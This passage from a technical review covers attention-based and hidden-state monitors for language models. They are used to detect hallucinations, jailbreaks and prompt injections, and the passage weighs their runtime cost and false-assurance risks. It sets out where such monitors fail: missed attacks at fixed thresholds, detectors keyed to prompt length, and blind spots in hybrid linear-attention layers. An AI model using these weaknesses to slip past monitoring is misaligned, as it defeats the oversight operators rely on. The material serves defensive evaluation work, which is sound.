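The fitted coefficients also show that in some heads, more attention to the prompt is associated with a higher chance of an unsupported answer, so attention to the document is not always a good sign. On summaries, a detector using only the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients reached 0.75, and one using the 100 with the most negative reached 0.74. Using the 100 heads with the largest coefficients by absolute value gave 0.83. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the negative heads help keep an answer consistent with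 itself, which requires attending to earlier output.

They also tested whether the score could be used to reduce unsupported content. The model generated eight candidates for the next eight tokens, kept the one with the best score, and repeated this until the summary was complete. On another collection of 1,000 news articles, the number of summaries with unsupported content fell from 510 to 414. This reduction is stronger evidence of usefulness than an AUROC, but the method requires the model to generate several times as much text.

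### Spectral features and sinks

Later detectors summarise the whole attention map. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat the map as a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose links are attention weights. They suspected that hallucinations accompany bottlenecks in the flow of information. Graph theorists look for bottlenecks in the eigenvalues of the Laplacian matrix, L = D − A, where A is the attention matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of the average attention each token receives from itself and later tokens.

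Eigenvalues normally take a lot of computation. But tokens attend only backwards, so every entry of L above the diagonal is zero, and the eigenvalues are simply the entries on the diagonal:

λᵢ = dᵢ − aᵢᵢ

Each "spectral" feature is the average attention a token receives, minus the attention it gives itself. LapEigvals takes the largest of these values from every head, compresses them, and trains a logistic regression on the result. Its AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.89 across six question sets and three models.

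A hallucination in these tests is any wrong answer, even if the prompt contained no text that could have corrected it. TriviaQA, for instance, has general-knowledge questions with no accompanying document. LapEigvals still reached 0.83 to 0.89 on TriviaQA, so it can't be measuring only whether the model used its sources.

Binkowski and colleagues (2026) pointed out that dᵢ is their sink score. Their detector, SinkProbe, leaves out the subtraction and uses the few highest sink scores of each head. Across four models and seven datasets, its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.90, and it was the best of seven attention-based methods in 23 of the 28 model-dataset combinations. Its leads were mostly small. Its average AUROC was about 0.01 higher than that of the lookback ratio with the same kind of classifier, which is no more than the typical variation between test splits.

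Binkowski and colleagues argue that the older methods work largely because they detect sinks. The argument is more convincing for some methods than for others. The formula for LapEigvals links it exactly to sinks. A detector called LLM-Check averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself, which falls when attention moves to a sink. Another detector builds the shortest tree connecting the response to the prompt, using one minus the attention weight as the distance, so heavily attended tokens tend to join the tree. The lookback ratio is linked to sinks only by the constraint that all weights sum to 1. Sinks probably don't fully explain the older methods' performance, since a trained version of LLM-Check beat SinkProbe by 0.05 on one set of mathematics problems.

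Their objection to reading the lookback ratio as a measure of grounding matters more for a monitor. The ratio counts attention to a sink at the start of the prompt as attention to the prompt. In the example above, suppose that 75 of the 80 percentage points go to the first token. The other 499 prompt tokens then share 5% of the attention. The head barely attends to the document, but the ratio is still 0.44. Excluding the first token would lower it to 0.05. Binkowski and colleagues write that prompt sinks "reflect attention collapse rather than reliable grounding". Sinks in the generated text do lower the ratio, and the researchers associate those sinks closely with hallucinations.

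An operator could compute the ratio without the first token and give the classifier that token's weight as a separate feature. The weight is worth keeping because Binkowski and colleagues found that the leading sink alone carries a strong signal.

Detectors with AUROCs of this size still miss many hallucinations at a practical threshold. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) tracks how loops in the attention graph form and break up from layer to layer. On human-labelled passages, its best version reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83 for all three models. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught 27%, 36% and 46% of the hallucinated passages. These percentages are consistent with a test set containing only 56 hallucinated passages, so the differences between the models may be due to chance.

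### Prediction without attribution

The leading sink is usually a marker that opens every prompt and carries no content. Its attention weight helps predict wrong answers even though the marker is not a plausible source of them, so a statistic can predict failure without identifying the input that caused it.

These detectors could not identify that input even in principle. The lookback ratio adds up attention over the whole prompt, so it cannot single out a sentence. LapEigvals and SinkProbe sort their values before classification, which discards the tokens' positions. A token with a sink score of 0.4 produces the same feature whether it is in the question or in a retrieved page.

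The clearest demonstration comes from models that describe images. In *PAS*, Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025) tried to detect objects that a model mentions but the picture doesn't contain. They suspected that a model makes this mistake when it relies on its own earlier words instead of the image, so they measured the attention from each object word to four parts of the input. The table gives the AUROC for attention in the first layer, averaged over three models on one image collection.

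| Part that receives the attention | Sign of an invented object | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier output | More attention | 0.848 |
| Instruction | Less attention | 0.847 |
| Start marker | Less attention | 0.835 |
| Image | Less attention | 0.821 |

The instruction was always the same request to describe the image in detail, so it can't explain why a model invents a bottle in one picture and not in another. Yet attention to the instruction predicts invented objects as well as attention to the earlier output does. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which makes the four attention shares sum to 1, so a change in one affects the others.

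Word position may explain the result more simply. First-layer attention is computed before any head in the language model has combined the image with the text, so it can hardly reflect the model's interpretation of the image. Total attention to earlier output also tends to grow as that output gets longer. If models invent more objects towards the end of a description, the score could partly measure how late a word comes. A detector that used only the word's position would show how much of the 0.848 position accounts for.

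Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tried something closer to a causal measurement, replacing the image with others, one for each type of object in the collection, and comparing the model's predictions with and without the real picture. If the prediction barely changed, the model had not depended on the image. Across two collections, the three versions of this test averaged AUROCs of 0.745, 0.802 and 0.822, compared with 0.850 for first-layer attention to earlier output. The swaps needed up to 80 extra runs per word and predicted errors less well, but they measure dependence on the image much more directly.

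Another reason not to expect the alarm to explain an unsupported answer is that a detail the model made up may come from patterns it learned in training and have no source in the prompt. An attribution method will still rank one of the prompt's sentences first. A reviewer who receives the alarm should therefore check the claim against the document rather than look for a sentence that caused it.

### LEMON and the problem of matching heads

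Like AT2, a detector with one coefficient per head is tied to the model that supplied its training data. Chuang and colleagues transferred theirs from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B by running both models on the same texts and fitting a linear map from the larger model's 1,600 heads to the smaller one's 1,024. Even though the models belong to the same family, the AUROC on marked spans from a new task was 0.74 or 0.78 after the transfer, against 0.84 for detectors trained on the larger model.

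*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for models that contributed none of its training data. It first shows that attention heads match poorly between models. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had each described a restaurant from a data record, and both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday, although the record listed it as closed on Mondays. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, so the paper compares their lookback ratios at the word "Sunday" head by head and finds a correlation of 0.04. Across 104 unsupported words that both models wrote, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

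There was no reason to expect a match. Head numbers are arbitrary because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads, together with their value and output matrices, doesn't change what the layer computes. Layers do have a fixed order, but layer 20 is at a different relative depth in a model with 28 layers than in one with 40.

LEMON therefore ignores the numbering. It turns the response into a graph with one node for every eight tokens, plus a single node for the whole prompt. The links carry the attention weights of every head, after the system has dropped weights below 0.1. The nodes also carry the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Each node n then updates its numbers h using those of the earlier nodes m that it attends to:

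hₙ ← u((1 + ε)hₙ + Σₘ (hₘ + eₘₙ))

Here eₘₙ represents the attention on the link, ε is a learned number and u is a learned function. In one version of LEMON, u processes each head separately, using the same function for all of them. In the other, u combines information across heads and layers in a way that does not depend on the order of the heads. A small transformer then combines the nodes in sequence, and the last step averages over all heads and layers, so renumbering the heads does not change the score.

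As a tradeoff, LEMON can't learn a negative coefficient for a particular head. It also can't identify a particular sentence in the prompt, because the whole prompt is a single node. In a long prompt, few tokens other than a sink are likely to pass the threshold of 0.1, so this node may mostly describe attention to sinks.

### How well LEMON detects hallucinations

Bar-Shalom and colleagues used 16 models and six datasets in all. For the main hallucination test, they trained LEMON on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model. The strongest baseline was the probability the model assigned to its own words. The table shows results for the version of LEMON that keeps attention heads separate, averaged over the six models.

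| Task | Token probability | LEMON | LEMON's weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from passages | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.68 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Summarising news | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.62 (Mistral-Nemo) |
| Describing data records | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 (Mistral-7B) |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 (Mistral-Nemo) |

Most of the gain comes from question answering. On summaries and data records, LEMON leads by only five or six points, and for Mistral-7B the token probability was better on both. A classifier on raw lookback ratios scored 0.51, which is close to chance, and matching heads with similar average ratios raised this to 0.57. LEMON dropped to 0.59 when its update function used the head numbering, so ignoring head order matters.

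Attention accounts for about half of LEMON's ten-point lead over the baseline. The rest comes from learning to use the token probabilities better. The baseline is an untrained average, while LEMON is a trained network that receives the token probabilities as well as attention. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained a transformer on the probabilities alone, it reached 0.645, about halfway between the two.

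The labels make LEMON's absolute scores somewhat uncertain. LEMON averaged 0.73 on the three models whose responses people had labelled, and 0.66 on the three whose responses another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, had labelled. A check of 90 responses found that Qwen often flagged claims that the source supported, such as free Wi-Fi and outdoor seating that were both in the record. LEMON's real performance on the models with Qwen's labels could be better than 0.66.

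LEMON's largest gain over token probability, 14 points, came from a test on ten further models, which answered general-knowledge questions from memory. LEMON's AUROC averaged 0.68 and token probability's averaged 0.54. On one of the ten models, token probability scored 0.36, well below chance, and without that model LEMON's lead would be 11 points. LEMON did best on SmolLM2-1.7B, at about 0.80, and worst on Phi-4-mini, at 0.55 to 0.56, where token probability scored 0.60. Each result is based on at most 100 responses.

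LEMON produces a score while the model is still writing, so an operator can stop a response partway. For Llama-2-13B answering questions from passages, stopping early enough to withhold 10% of the text cut the share of hallucinated content by more than 43% and left 73% of responses complete. But for Qwen2.5-3B describing data records, LEMON was no better than token probability over the full range of thresholds. Monitoring added 6% to 8% to the generation time, measured on one response from Llama-2-13B.

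An operator with labelled data has less reason to use LEMON. With ten labelled examples from the new model, a classifier using LEMON's internal features beat one using lookback ratios by about two points, but with more examples the two were about equal.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Bar-Shalom and colleagues added the same 119-character string, apparent gibberish found by an automated search, to each of 3,000 harmful requests. LEMON had to predict from the prompt alone, before the model wrote anything, whether the attack would work.

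The baseline follows the idea behind Attention Tracker. It averages the attention from the last prompt token to the system prompt over all heads and treats a low average as a warning. The table gives the AUROC for each model when that model was left out of training.

| Model | Attacks that worked | Attention to system prompt | LEMON, heads exchange information | LEMON, heads separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
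| Llama-2-7B | 9% | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Llama-2-13B | 8% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 52% | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Mean | 26% | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The scores are lower than for hallucinations, and the weakest result is for Mistral-Nemo, the model most vulnerable to the attack. LEMON's lead may also be partly due to the baseline having little text to measure in four of the six models. Those four had only a marker of two to four tokens in place of a system message, while the two Qwen models had a real one of 24 tokens. On the Qwen models, the baseline averaged 0.68, higher than both versions of LEMON (0.62 and 0.67).

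Every prompt in this test contained the attack, so the negative examples were failed attacks rather than ordinary requests. The AUROC therefore doesn't measure how often LEMON would flag a harmless user. The attack string was also the same in every prompt, so the prompts differed only in their requests. LEMON may have learned which kinds of harmful request models tend to answer, and a text-only classifier might do that equally well. Testing one on the same prompts would show how much attention contributes.

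Even if the 0.65 figure is accurate, it is a weak basis for an alarm. If the scores of successful and failed attacks follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of failed attacks would catch about 14% of successful ones.

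## What attention signals cost at run time and what they add

Attention weights require almost no extra arithmetic, but the software that serves large models discards them almost as soon as it has computed them.

### Why serving software discards the weights

For a text of n tokens, each head has a table of n × n attention weights. At two bytes per weight, one layer of 32 heads needs

32 × n² × 2 bytes

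which is about 1 GB for 4,096 tokens and 69 GB for 32,768. FlashAttention, the default method in the serving engines vLLM and SGLang, never builds this table. As Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, explain, it works through the earlier tokens in blocks, adds each block's contribution to the head's output and discards the scores.

A detector that needs attention weights can switch the model to "eager" attention, which stores them. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests of injection detectors, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB on an input of 2,048 tokens, while a classifier that read hidden states needed 2.2 GB. The extra 7.9 GB is about the size of all the attention weights from 1,024 heads. Storing these weights for an input 16 times as long would take 256 times as much memory, or roughly 2,000 GB.

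Nearly all of that memory is wasted, because both attention detectors use only the last token's row of each table. For 1,024 heads and 2,048 tokens, those rows take 4 MB. Recomputing them from the queries and keys takes about 0.3 billion multiplications, compared with about 16 trillion for a forward pass of a model with 8 billion parameters. Kawasaki and Lee suggest this as a future improvement. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) applies the same idea to robot control. It saves the hidden states that enter one attention layer and rebuilds only the weights from the robot's action tokens to the camera image, so FlashAttention can stay on.

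Eager attention can run about as fast as FlashAttention-2 on a small model. *VisConf* (2026) replayed stored answers through a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with each method. Eager attention took 0.99 times as long as FlashAttention-2 with 8 candidate answers per prompt, 1.01 times as long with 16 and 1.18 times as long with 32. For long inputs, memory use is a bigger problem than speed.

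### A running sum instead of a table

Most detectors reduce each row of attention weights to a few numbers. The lookback ratio, for instance, needs only the total attention on the prompt. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) compute such totals while FlashAttention runs, without storing the weights.

The difficulty is that the softmax divides by a sum over all available tokens, which is unknown until the last block. FlashAttention therefore keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running sum ℓ of exponentials measured relative to m. When a block with scores sⱼ arrives, it updates both:

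m′ = max(m, maxⱼ sⱼ)

ℓ ← e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ − m′)

The factor e^(m − m′) converts the old sum to the new maximum. Volodichev and colleagues add a second sum, A, that follows the same rule but counts only prompt tokens:

A ← e^(m − m′) A + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′) over the prompt tokens in the block

After the last block, A/ℓ is the prompt's share of the attention. For example, suppose the first block contains two prompt tokens with scores of 2 and 1, and the second contains two response tokens with scores of 3 and 0. After the first block, A and ℓ are both 1 + 0.37 = 1.37. The second block raises the maximum score from 2 to 3, which shrinks both to 0.50. The response tokens then add 1.05 to ℓ and nothing to A, so the prompt's share is 0.50 / 1.55 = 0.32. An ordinary softmax over all four scores gives the same result.

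Other statistics need different amounts of extra work, which Volodichev and colleagues divide into four tiers.

| Tier | Extra work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fused | Updating running sums | Attention on the prompt, entropy, largest weight |
| Lookup | Recomputing a few scores per response token | Attention to the token itself, the previous token or the first token |
| Rescore | Computing every score a second time | Total attention that each token receives |
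| Dense | Storing the response tokens' rows in full | Complete attention maps, some graph-based detectors |

Attention Tracker's focus score would fit the fused tier, with one sum for the instruction and one for the data. Scoring 100 sentences with AT2 would take 100 sums per head. SinkProbe falls into the rescore tier because its sink scores add up weights from many rows. Each row has its own denominator, and the software discards the row's scores before it finishes computing that denominator.

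Blum and colleagues instead use a modified FlashAttention inside vLLM that exports only the attention weights above a threshold. Each row of weights sums to 1, so at most ten weights in a row can reach 0.1, and the exported list stays short however long the prompt is. This would suit LEMON, which ignores weights below 0.1. Blum and colleagues tested ten monitoring and steering applications, including a jailbreak detector, and describe the overhead as negligible.

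### Overhead on short and long inputs

Volodichev and colleagues timed the forward pass of Qwen3-8B on one H100 GPU while computing the statistics behind five published detectors at once for all 1,152 heads. The pass took 16% longer with 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer with 35,000. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the overhead fell from about 170% to 6%.

The percentage falls largely because a fixed delay is a smaller share of a longer run. Most of the delay on short inputs comes from Python code that prepares and launches the extra steps. On five inputs of 90 to 253 tokens, the forward pass of Qwen3-8B took 108 milliseconds instead of 33, although the GPU's working time rose only from 13 to 18 milliseconds. Compiled code could remove most of this delay. Without it, a service that handles many short requests would slow down by far more than 16%.

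The overhead also depends on the length of the response, because the method computes statistics only for response tokens. In tests of a single attention layer on inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the first three tiers together added 16% to 19% to the layer's time when the response made up a tenth of the text, and 53% to 58% when it made up half. The percentages are lower for the whole model, because its other components take time too. For texts of the same total length, a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning would probably have a higher overhead than one that gives a short answer about a long document.

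Memory is no longer a problem with this method. Its statistics take 22.5 KiB per response token, or about 22 MiB for a 1,000-token response. On one 7,200-token input with a 785-token response, the new method added 23 MiB and 53 milliseconds, compared with 2.1 GiB and 501 milliseconds for storing the response's attention rows one layer at a time.

However, the method needs the complete response, so it can't yet compute the statistics token by token during generation. Volodichev and colleagues say this would require a different kernel (a low-level GPU program), which they have not written. An operator could use the current version to hold back a finished answer or check a tool call before it runs, but not to stop an answer halfway. LEMON can stop an answer halfway, and it adds 6% to 8% to generation time.

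### What attention adds to hidden states

A forward pass also produces hidden states and next-token probabilities, which a monitor can use without a special kernel. Attention statistics are therefore worth extracting only if they improve on these signals.

Volodichev and colleagues tested this with four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model acted as a proxy that read a source text, a question and another model's answer. A logistic regression on the proxy's internal signals predicted whether the source supported the answer. Testing each proxy on three benchmarks gave 12 combinations.

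The hidden-state features were 64 components from one middle layer. The first set of attention features had seven low-compute statistics from the fused and lookup tiers, taken from a few heads. The second set, from the rescore tier, had 64 components of the sink scores across all heads. The table shows F1 averaged over the four proxies, with the best of nine language-model judges for comparison.

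| Signals | RAGTruth QA | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap attention features | 0.548 | 0.631 | 0.532 |
| Sink scores | 0.586 | 0.746 | 0.634 |
| Hidden states | 0.560 | 0.729 | 0.642 |
| Hidden states and cheap attention | 0.591 | 0.729 | 0.634 |
| Hidden states and sink scores | 0.573 | 0.759 | 0.655 |
| Hidden states and token probabilities | 0.562 | 0.734 | 0.632 |
| The same two and cheap attention | 0.569 | 0.735 | 0.649 |
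| Best judge (Qwen3.5-9B) | 0.623 | 0.755 | 0.655 |

Volodichev and colleagues report that attention features significantly improved F1 in 6 of the 12 combinations and never significantly lowered it, but the six gains were measured against different baselines. Four were gains over hidden states alone, two with the low-compute features on RAGTruth and two with the sink scores on HaluBench. The other two were gains only over token probabilities. When the detector already had both hidden states and token probabilities, adding the low-compute features brought no significant gain in any of the 12 combinations. Volodichev and colleagues did not test adding sink scores to such a detector.

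The test sets contained only 150 to 546 groups of related examples, so the tests could have missed small gains. The comparison may also overstate what attention adds, because the hidden-state features came from a single layer while the sink scores came from all of them. Some of the improvement might come from covering more layers, and a probe that read hidden states from several layers might achieve it without attention.

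The low-compute features are weak on their own, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.66 on HaluBench and 0.64 to 0.67 on TRIVIA+. A simple classifier that used only the words of the answer, not the source, reached 0.66 on both. The sink scores are much more informative, but they require the second pass over all the scores.

How the proxies compare with judges depends on the benchmark. The proxy with 4 billion parameters, using hidden states and sink scores, reached an F1 of 0.776 on HaluBench and 0.674 on TRIVIA+, beating the best judge on both. On RAGTruth, the smallest proxy, using hidden states and attention features that take little compute, reached an F1 of 0.637, slightly above the judge's 0.623. But the judge's AUROC on RAGTruth was clearly better, at 0.909, while no proxy exceeded 0.880.

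The proxies also had far more training data than the judges. Each detector was trained on 2,263 to 4,206 labelled examples from the benchmark used to test it, while a judge's prompt contained at most eight examples. In a separate experiment, Volodichev and colleagues fitted attention-based detectors on one of HaluBench's six sources and tested them on the other five. A simplified Lookback Lens lost 0.15 AUROC on average and fell to 0.51. Two detectors with little or nothing to fit lost at most 0.01, but one of them scored only 0.38 to 0.41 on one source, regardless of which source it was fitted on. An operator without labelled examples from their own documents would have little reason to prefer such detectors to a judge.

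### Hidden-state probes in production

Hidden states are easier to collect than attention weights. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that copies internal values out of a running model, with an average overhead of about 6% in moderate online serving. Copying the residual stream left the model's output bit-for-bit identical. The tool could not access attention weights. A monitor could rebuild them from the queries and keys, but copying those slightly changed the output at 16-bit precision.

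*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed serving measurements. Its probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads the hidden states of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, at every token. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, and the system releases each token only after the probe has scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the model's four GPUs, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth GPU cut the throughput loss to 0.6%, but throughput per GPU was then about 20% lower than without monitoring.

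Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. At those thresholds, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in long agent conversations, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model used as a judge. The probe had learned from over a million passages labelled by another language model, so part of its lead may come from having learned that model's interpretation of the policy. On isolated requests, all three judges in the study separated harmful from harmless cases better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

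Google's work with Gemini shows that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on its design. Kramár and colleagues estimate that the probe they selected costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model judge. Its weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the uncertainty is large. A cascade of the probe and the judge beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. A simple linear probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, while the selected probe missed 3%. But the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, twice as many as Flash missed.

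Some of these probes are called "attention probes", but they learn their own weights for combining hidden states from different tokens and don't use the monitored model's attention weights. Their results are therefore not evidence for the attention-based detectors discussed here.

No published test appears to compare an attention-based monitor with a hidden-state probe on the same live traffic with the same labels. The available evidence favours probes for operators with plenty of labelled data, since probes already work during generation and in production. Attention may be better when labels are scarce, as it was for Kawasaki and Lee on unfamiliar injection datasets.

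### Second passes and judges

A second forward pass takes much more computation than either kind of internal monitor, but it can test what caused an action. Kawasaki and Lee describe MELON, a defence that repeats each step of an agent's work with the user's instruction hidden. If the agent makes the same tool call anyway, something else in its context must have prompted it, so MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. This doubles the computation for every step. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, runs 10 to 50 randomly altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote.

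The proxy detectors also need a second pass, although the model that runs it can be much smaller than the one being monitored. Qwen3-0.6B processes 2,000 tokens in under 100 milliseconds even with all the attention statistics switched on. For such a detector, an overhead of 1.4% or 16% is what the attention statistics add to a pass that the operator already runs.

A judge needs no access to the monitored model's internals and can apply a new policy as soon as someone writes it down. It also works well as a second stage after a monitor that uses little compute, such as an attention score or probe. If the first monitor sends 5% of requests to a judge that uses as much compute per request as the main model, the judge adds about 5% to the total compute instead of doubling it. But the combination can't catch an attack that the first monitor doesn't flag.

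### Models without full attention maps

Commercial interfaces to closed models generally don't reveal attention weights, so customers can't run Attention Tracker on them. A proxy model can still check the closed model's answer against the source. However, attention in one model hardly predicted how deleting a sentence would affect another. A proxy may therefore be useful for flagging unsupported answers, but it can't show which sentence led the closed model to write them.

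Open models often provide only partial attention signals. Gemma 4's sliding-window layers, for example, reach back only 1,024 tokens. If 2,000 tokens of retrieved data follow a user's instruction, every head in those layers gives the instruction a weight of zero, so each head's focus score is zero whether or not the data contain an attack. The kernels of Volodichev and colleagues don't support sliding-window layers and run them without collecting statistics.

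Other models replace most of their softmax attention with linear attention or Mamba-2 layers. Both kinds of layer carry earlier text forward in a fixed-size running summary, so they have no attention weights. The table uses the layer counts in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

| Model family | Softmax attention |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (35B, 122B, 397B) | 10 of 40, 12 of 48 and 15 of 60 layers |
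| Nemotron-H (8B, 47B, 56B) | 4, 5 and 10 layers, alongside 24, 45 and 54 Mamba-2 layers |
| Zamba2 | About one layer in six, with shared attention blocks |
| Kimi Linear | A minority of layers |

Attention-based detectors can still work on such models. Attention Tracker reached an AUROC of 0.949 on successful attacks against Qwen3.6-35B, although Gupta and Tembey could read only 10 of the model's 40 layers and had to use the slower eager version.

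*HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for image descriptions. Its detector tracks how much attention a model gives to the image, the prompt and its own earlier words. The system switches on a correction method only when the pattern suggests that the model is about to name an object that isn't there, because the method can damage correct descriptions. After retraining for the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.88 with a false positive rate of 19%, so it would trigger an unnecessary correction in almost one in five normal cases.

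These results show that the remaining attention layers can support an alarm, but not that they account for everything the model processed. In a hybrid model, an injected instruction can also influence later tokens through the linear layers, which have no attention weights to inspect. Attention weights also don't show the effect of the output gates in Qwen3.5's softmax layers. A hidden-state probe can read the residual stream after every layer, so it has access to the combined result of the softmax and linear layers.

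## How a monitor with a good score can still give false assurance

AUROC measures how often a detector scores a bad case above a good one when given one of each. A deployed monitor processes thousands of good cases for every bad one, applies a single threshold to every case, and often runs on inputs unlike those in its test set. Each of these differences can make a detector with a high AUROC fail in use.

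### One attack in 10,000 inputs

Suppose one input in 10,000 contains an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs. In a million inputs, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 112 would be a real attack.

The monitor stays silent on the other 989,911 inputs, and 10 of these contain attacks. Silence therefore lowers the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000. If π is the share of inputs with an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

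P(attack | silence) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

When attacks and false alarms are both rare, the probability of an attack given no alarm is close to π(1 − d), where π is the base rate of attacks and d is the fraction the monitor detects. If detection drops to 30%, the monitor misses 70 of every 100 attacks, and the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of an attack only from 1 in 10,000 to about 0.7 in 10,000.

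Because attacks are rare, 99.99% of the inputs cleared by a monitor that never raised an alarm would be harmless. The weaker monitor's figure is 99.993%, which is barely better. The miss rates are much more informative, at 10% for the stronger monitor and 70% for the weaker one.

If the scores of attacks and harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor needs an AUROC of about 0.995 to catch 90% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless inputs. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch 50% of attacks, and one with 0.90 would catch 30%. Attention Tracker's AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.887 on successful attacks would mean catching about half and just over a quarter of them. Its real error rates are unknown because Gupta and Tembey did not fit a threshold.

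A monitor can catch far fewer bad cases than its AUROC would imply if its scores followed bell curves. Gao tested a hidden-state probe that predicted whether an agent that had just read an injected tool result would carry out the injection. The probe's AUROC over single attempts was 0.92, which with bell curves would mean catching 63% of the bad cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao then grouped up to ten attempts at the same task into one case and set a threshold meant to allow alarms on at most 5% of safe cases. That threshold was higher than every score in the test, so the probe raised no false alarms but also caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the injection at least once. An operator who looked only at the AUROC and the false-alarm rate would have thought the monitor was excellent.

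The monitor with the highest AUROC can also perform worse at the threshold where it is used. In an exploratory experiment on predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor to rank cases well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC was 0.918, down from 0.934 for the original monitor, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81.1% of cases instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. The method is not dependable, because a version trained for the 5% threshold did much worse than the original.

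### Error rates at fixed thresholds

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) measured error rates as well as AUROC for Attention Tracker and for PromptGuard, a text classifier. It tested them on ordinary language tasks from Open-Prompt-Injection and multiple-choice questions from a new benchmark, MMLU-PI.

| Detector and benchmark | AUROC | False alarms | Missed attacks |
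|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Open-Prompt-Injection | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker, MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard, Open-Prompt-Injection | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| PromptGuard, MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |

The second row is consistent because an AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless prompts score between 0.1 and 0.3 on one task, attacks score between 0.6 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. On another task, harmless prompts score between 0.05 and 0.2 and attacks between 0.3 and 0.6. Every attack still scores above every harmless prompt, but the same threshold now misses most of the attacks.

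Attention Tracker's ranking carried over to the multiple-choice questions, but its threshold did not. A lower threshold would have caught nearly every attack, but an operator needs examples from the new task to find it. The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks, because MMLU-PI has only 200 clean samples. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1.5% would have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on them, yet it would raise about 15,000 in a million clean inputs.

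In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the same method on email tasks where attackers tried to make an assistant send out private data. They used Gemma-2-9B, a smaller open model, because running the method on Gemini would have taken too much computation. The scores of harmless and attacked emails formed distinct groups with some overlap. At the looser of two thresholds, the detector caught 87% of one type of automatically generated attack and 69% of another, with 10% false alarms.

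If 10% of harmless inputs set off an alarm, the earlier million inputs would produce 99,990 false alarms and 87 or 69 true ones. This is probably too pessimistic, because Shi and colleagues report the highest false-alarm rate for any single harmless text, not the average. Still, a separate text classifier, ShieldGemma, had high detection rates and no false alarms in the same test, so an operator able to run it would have had little reason to prefer the attention score.

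### Detectors that learn the wrong thing

A detector can also get a high AUROC by picking up something that merely accompanies attacks in the test data, such as length. For example, an attention head might spread its attention evenly over all tokens, regardless of content. With a 20-token instruction and a 100-token web page, its focus score is 20/120, or 0.17. Adding a 30-token injection to the page lowers the score to 20/150, or 0.13. If all the clean pages have 100 tokens, this head separates attacked pages from clean ones with an AUROC of 1. Adding 30 tokens of harmless text to each clean page would reduce the AUROC to 0.5.

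Hidden-state probes can have the same problem. Li, Fan and Zhuang (*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, 2026) studied a model that operates web pages using their text and screenshots. When the injection was in the text, two probes reached AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier that used only four numbers, including the step in the task and the prompt's length, reached 1.000.

One of those numbers was the difference in length between each prompt and its clean version. This difference guarantees a perfect score, but no operator would have it in deployment. The test therefore could not distinguish recognising an instruction from noticing extra text, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on length. When the researchers compared the injections with harmless insertions of roughly the same length, both probes had an AUROC of 0.36, so they usually scored the harmless text higher.

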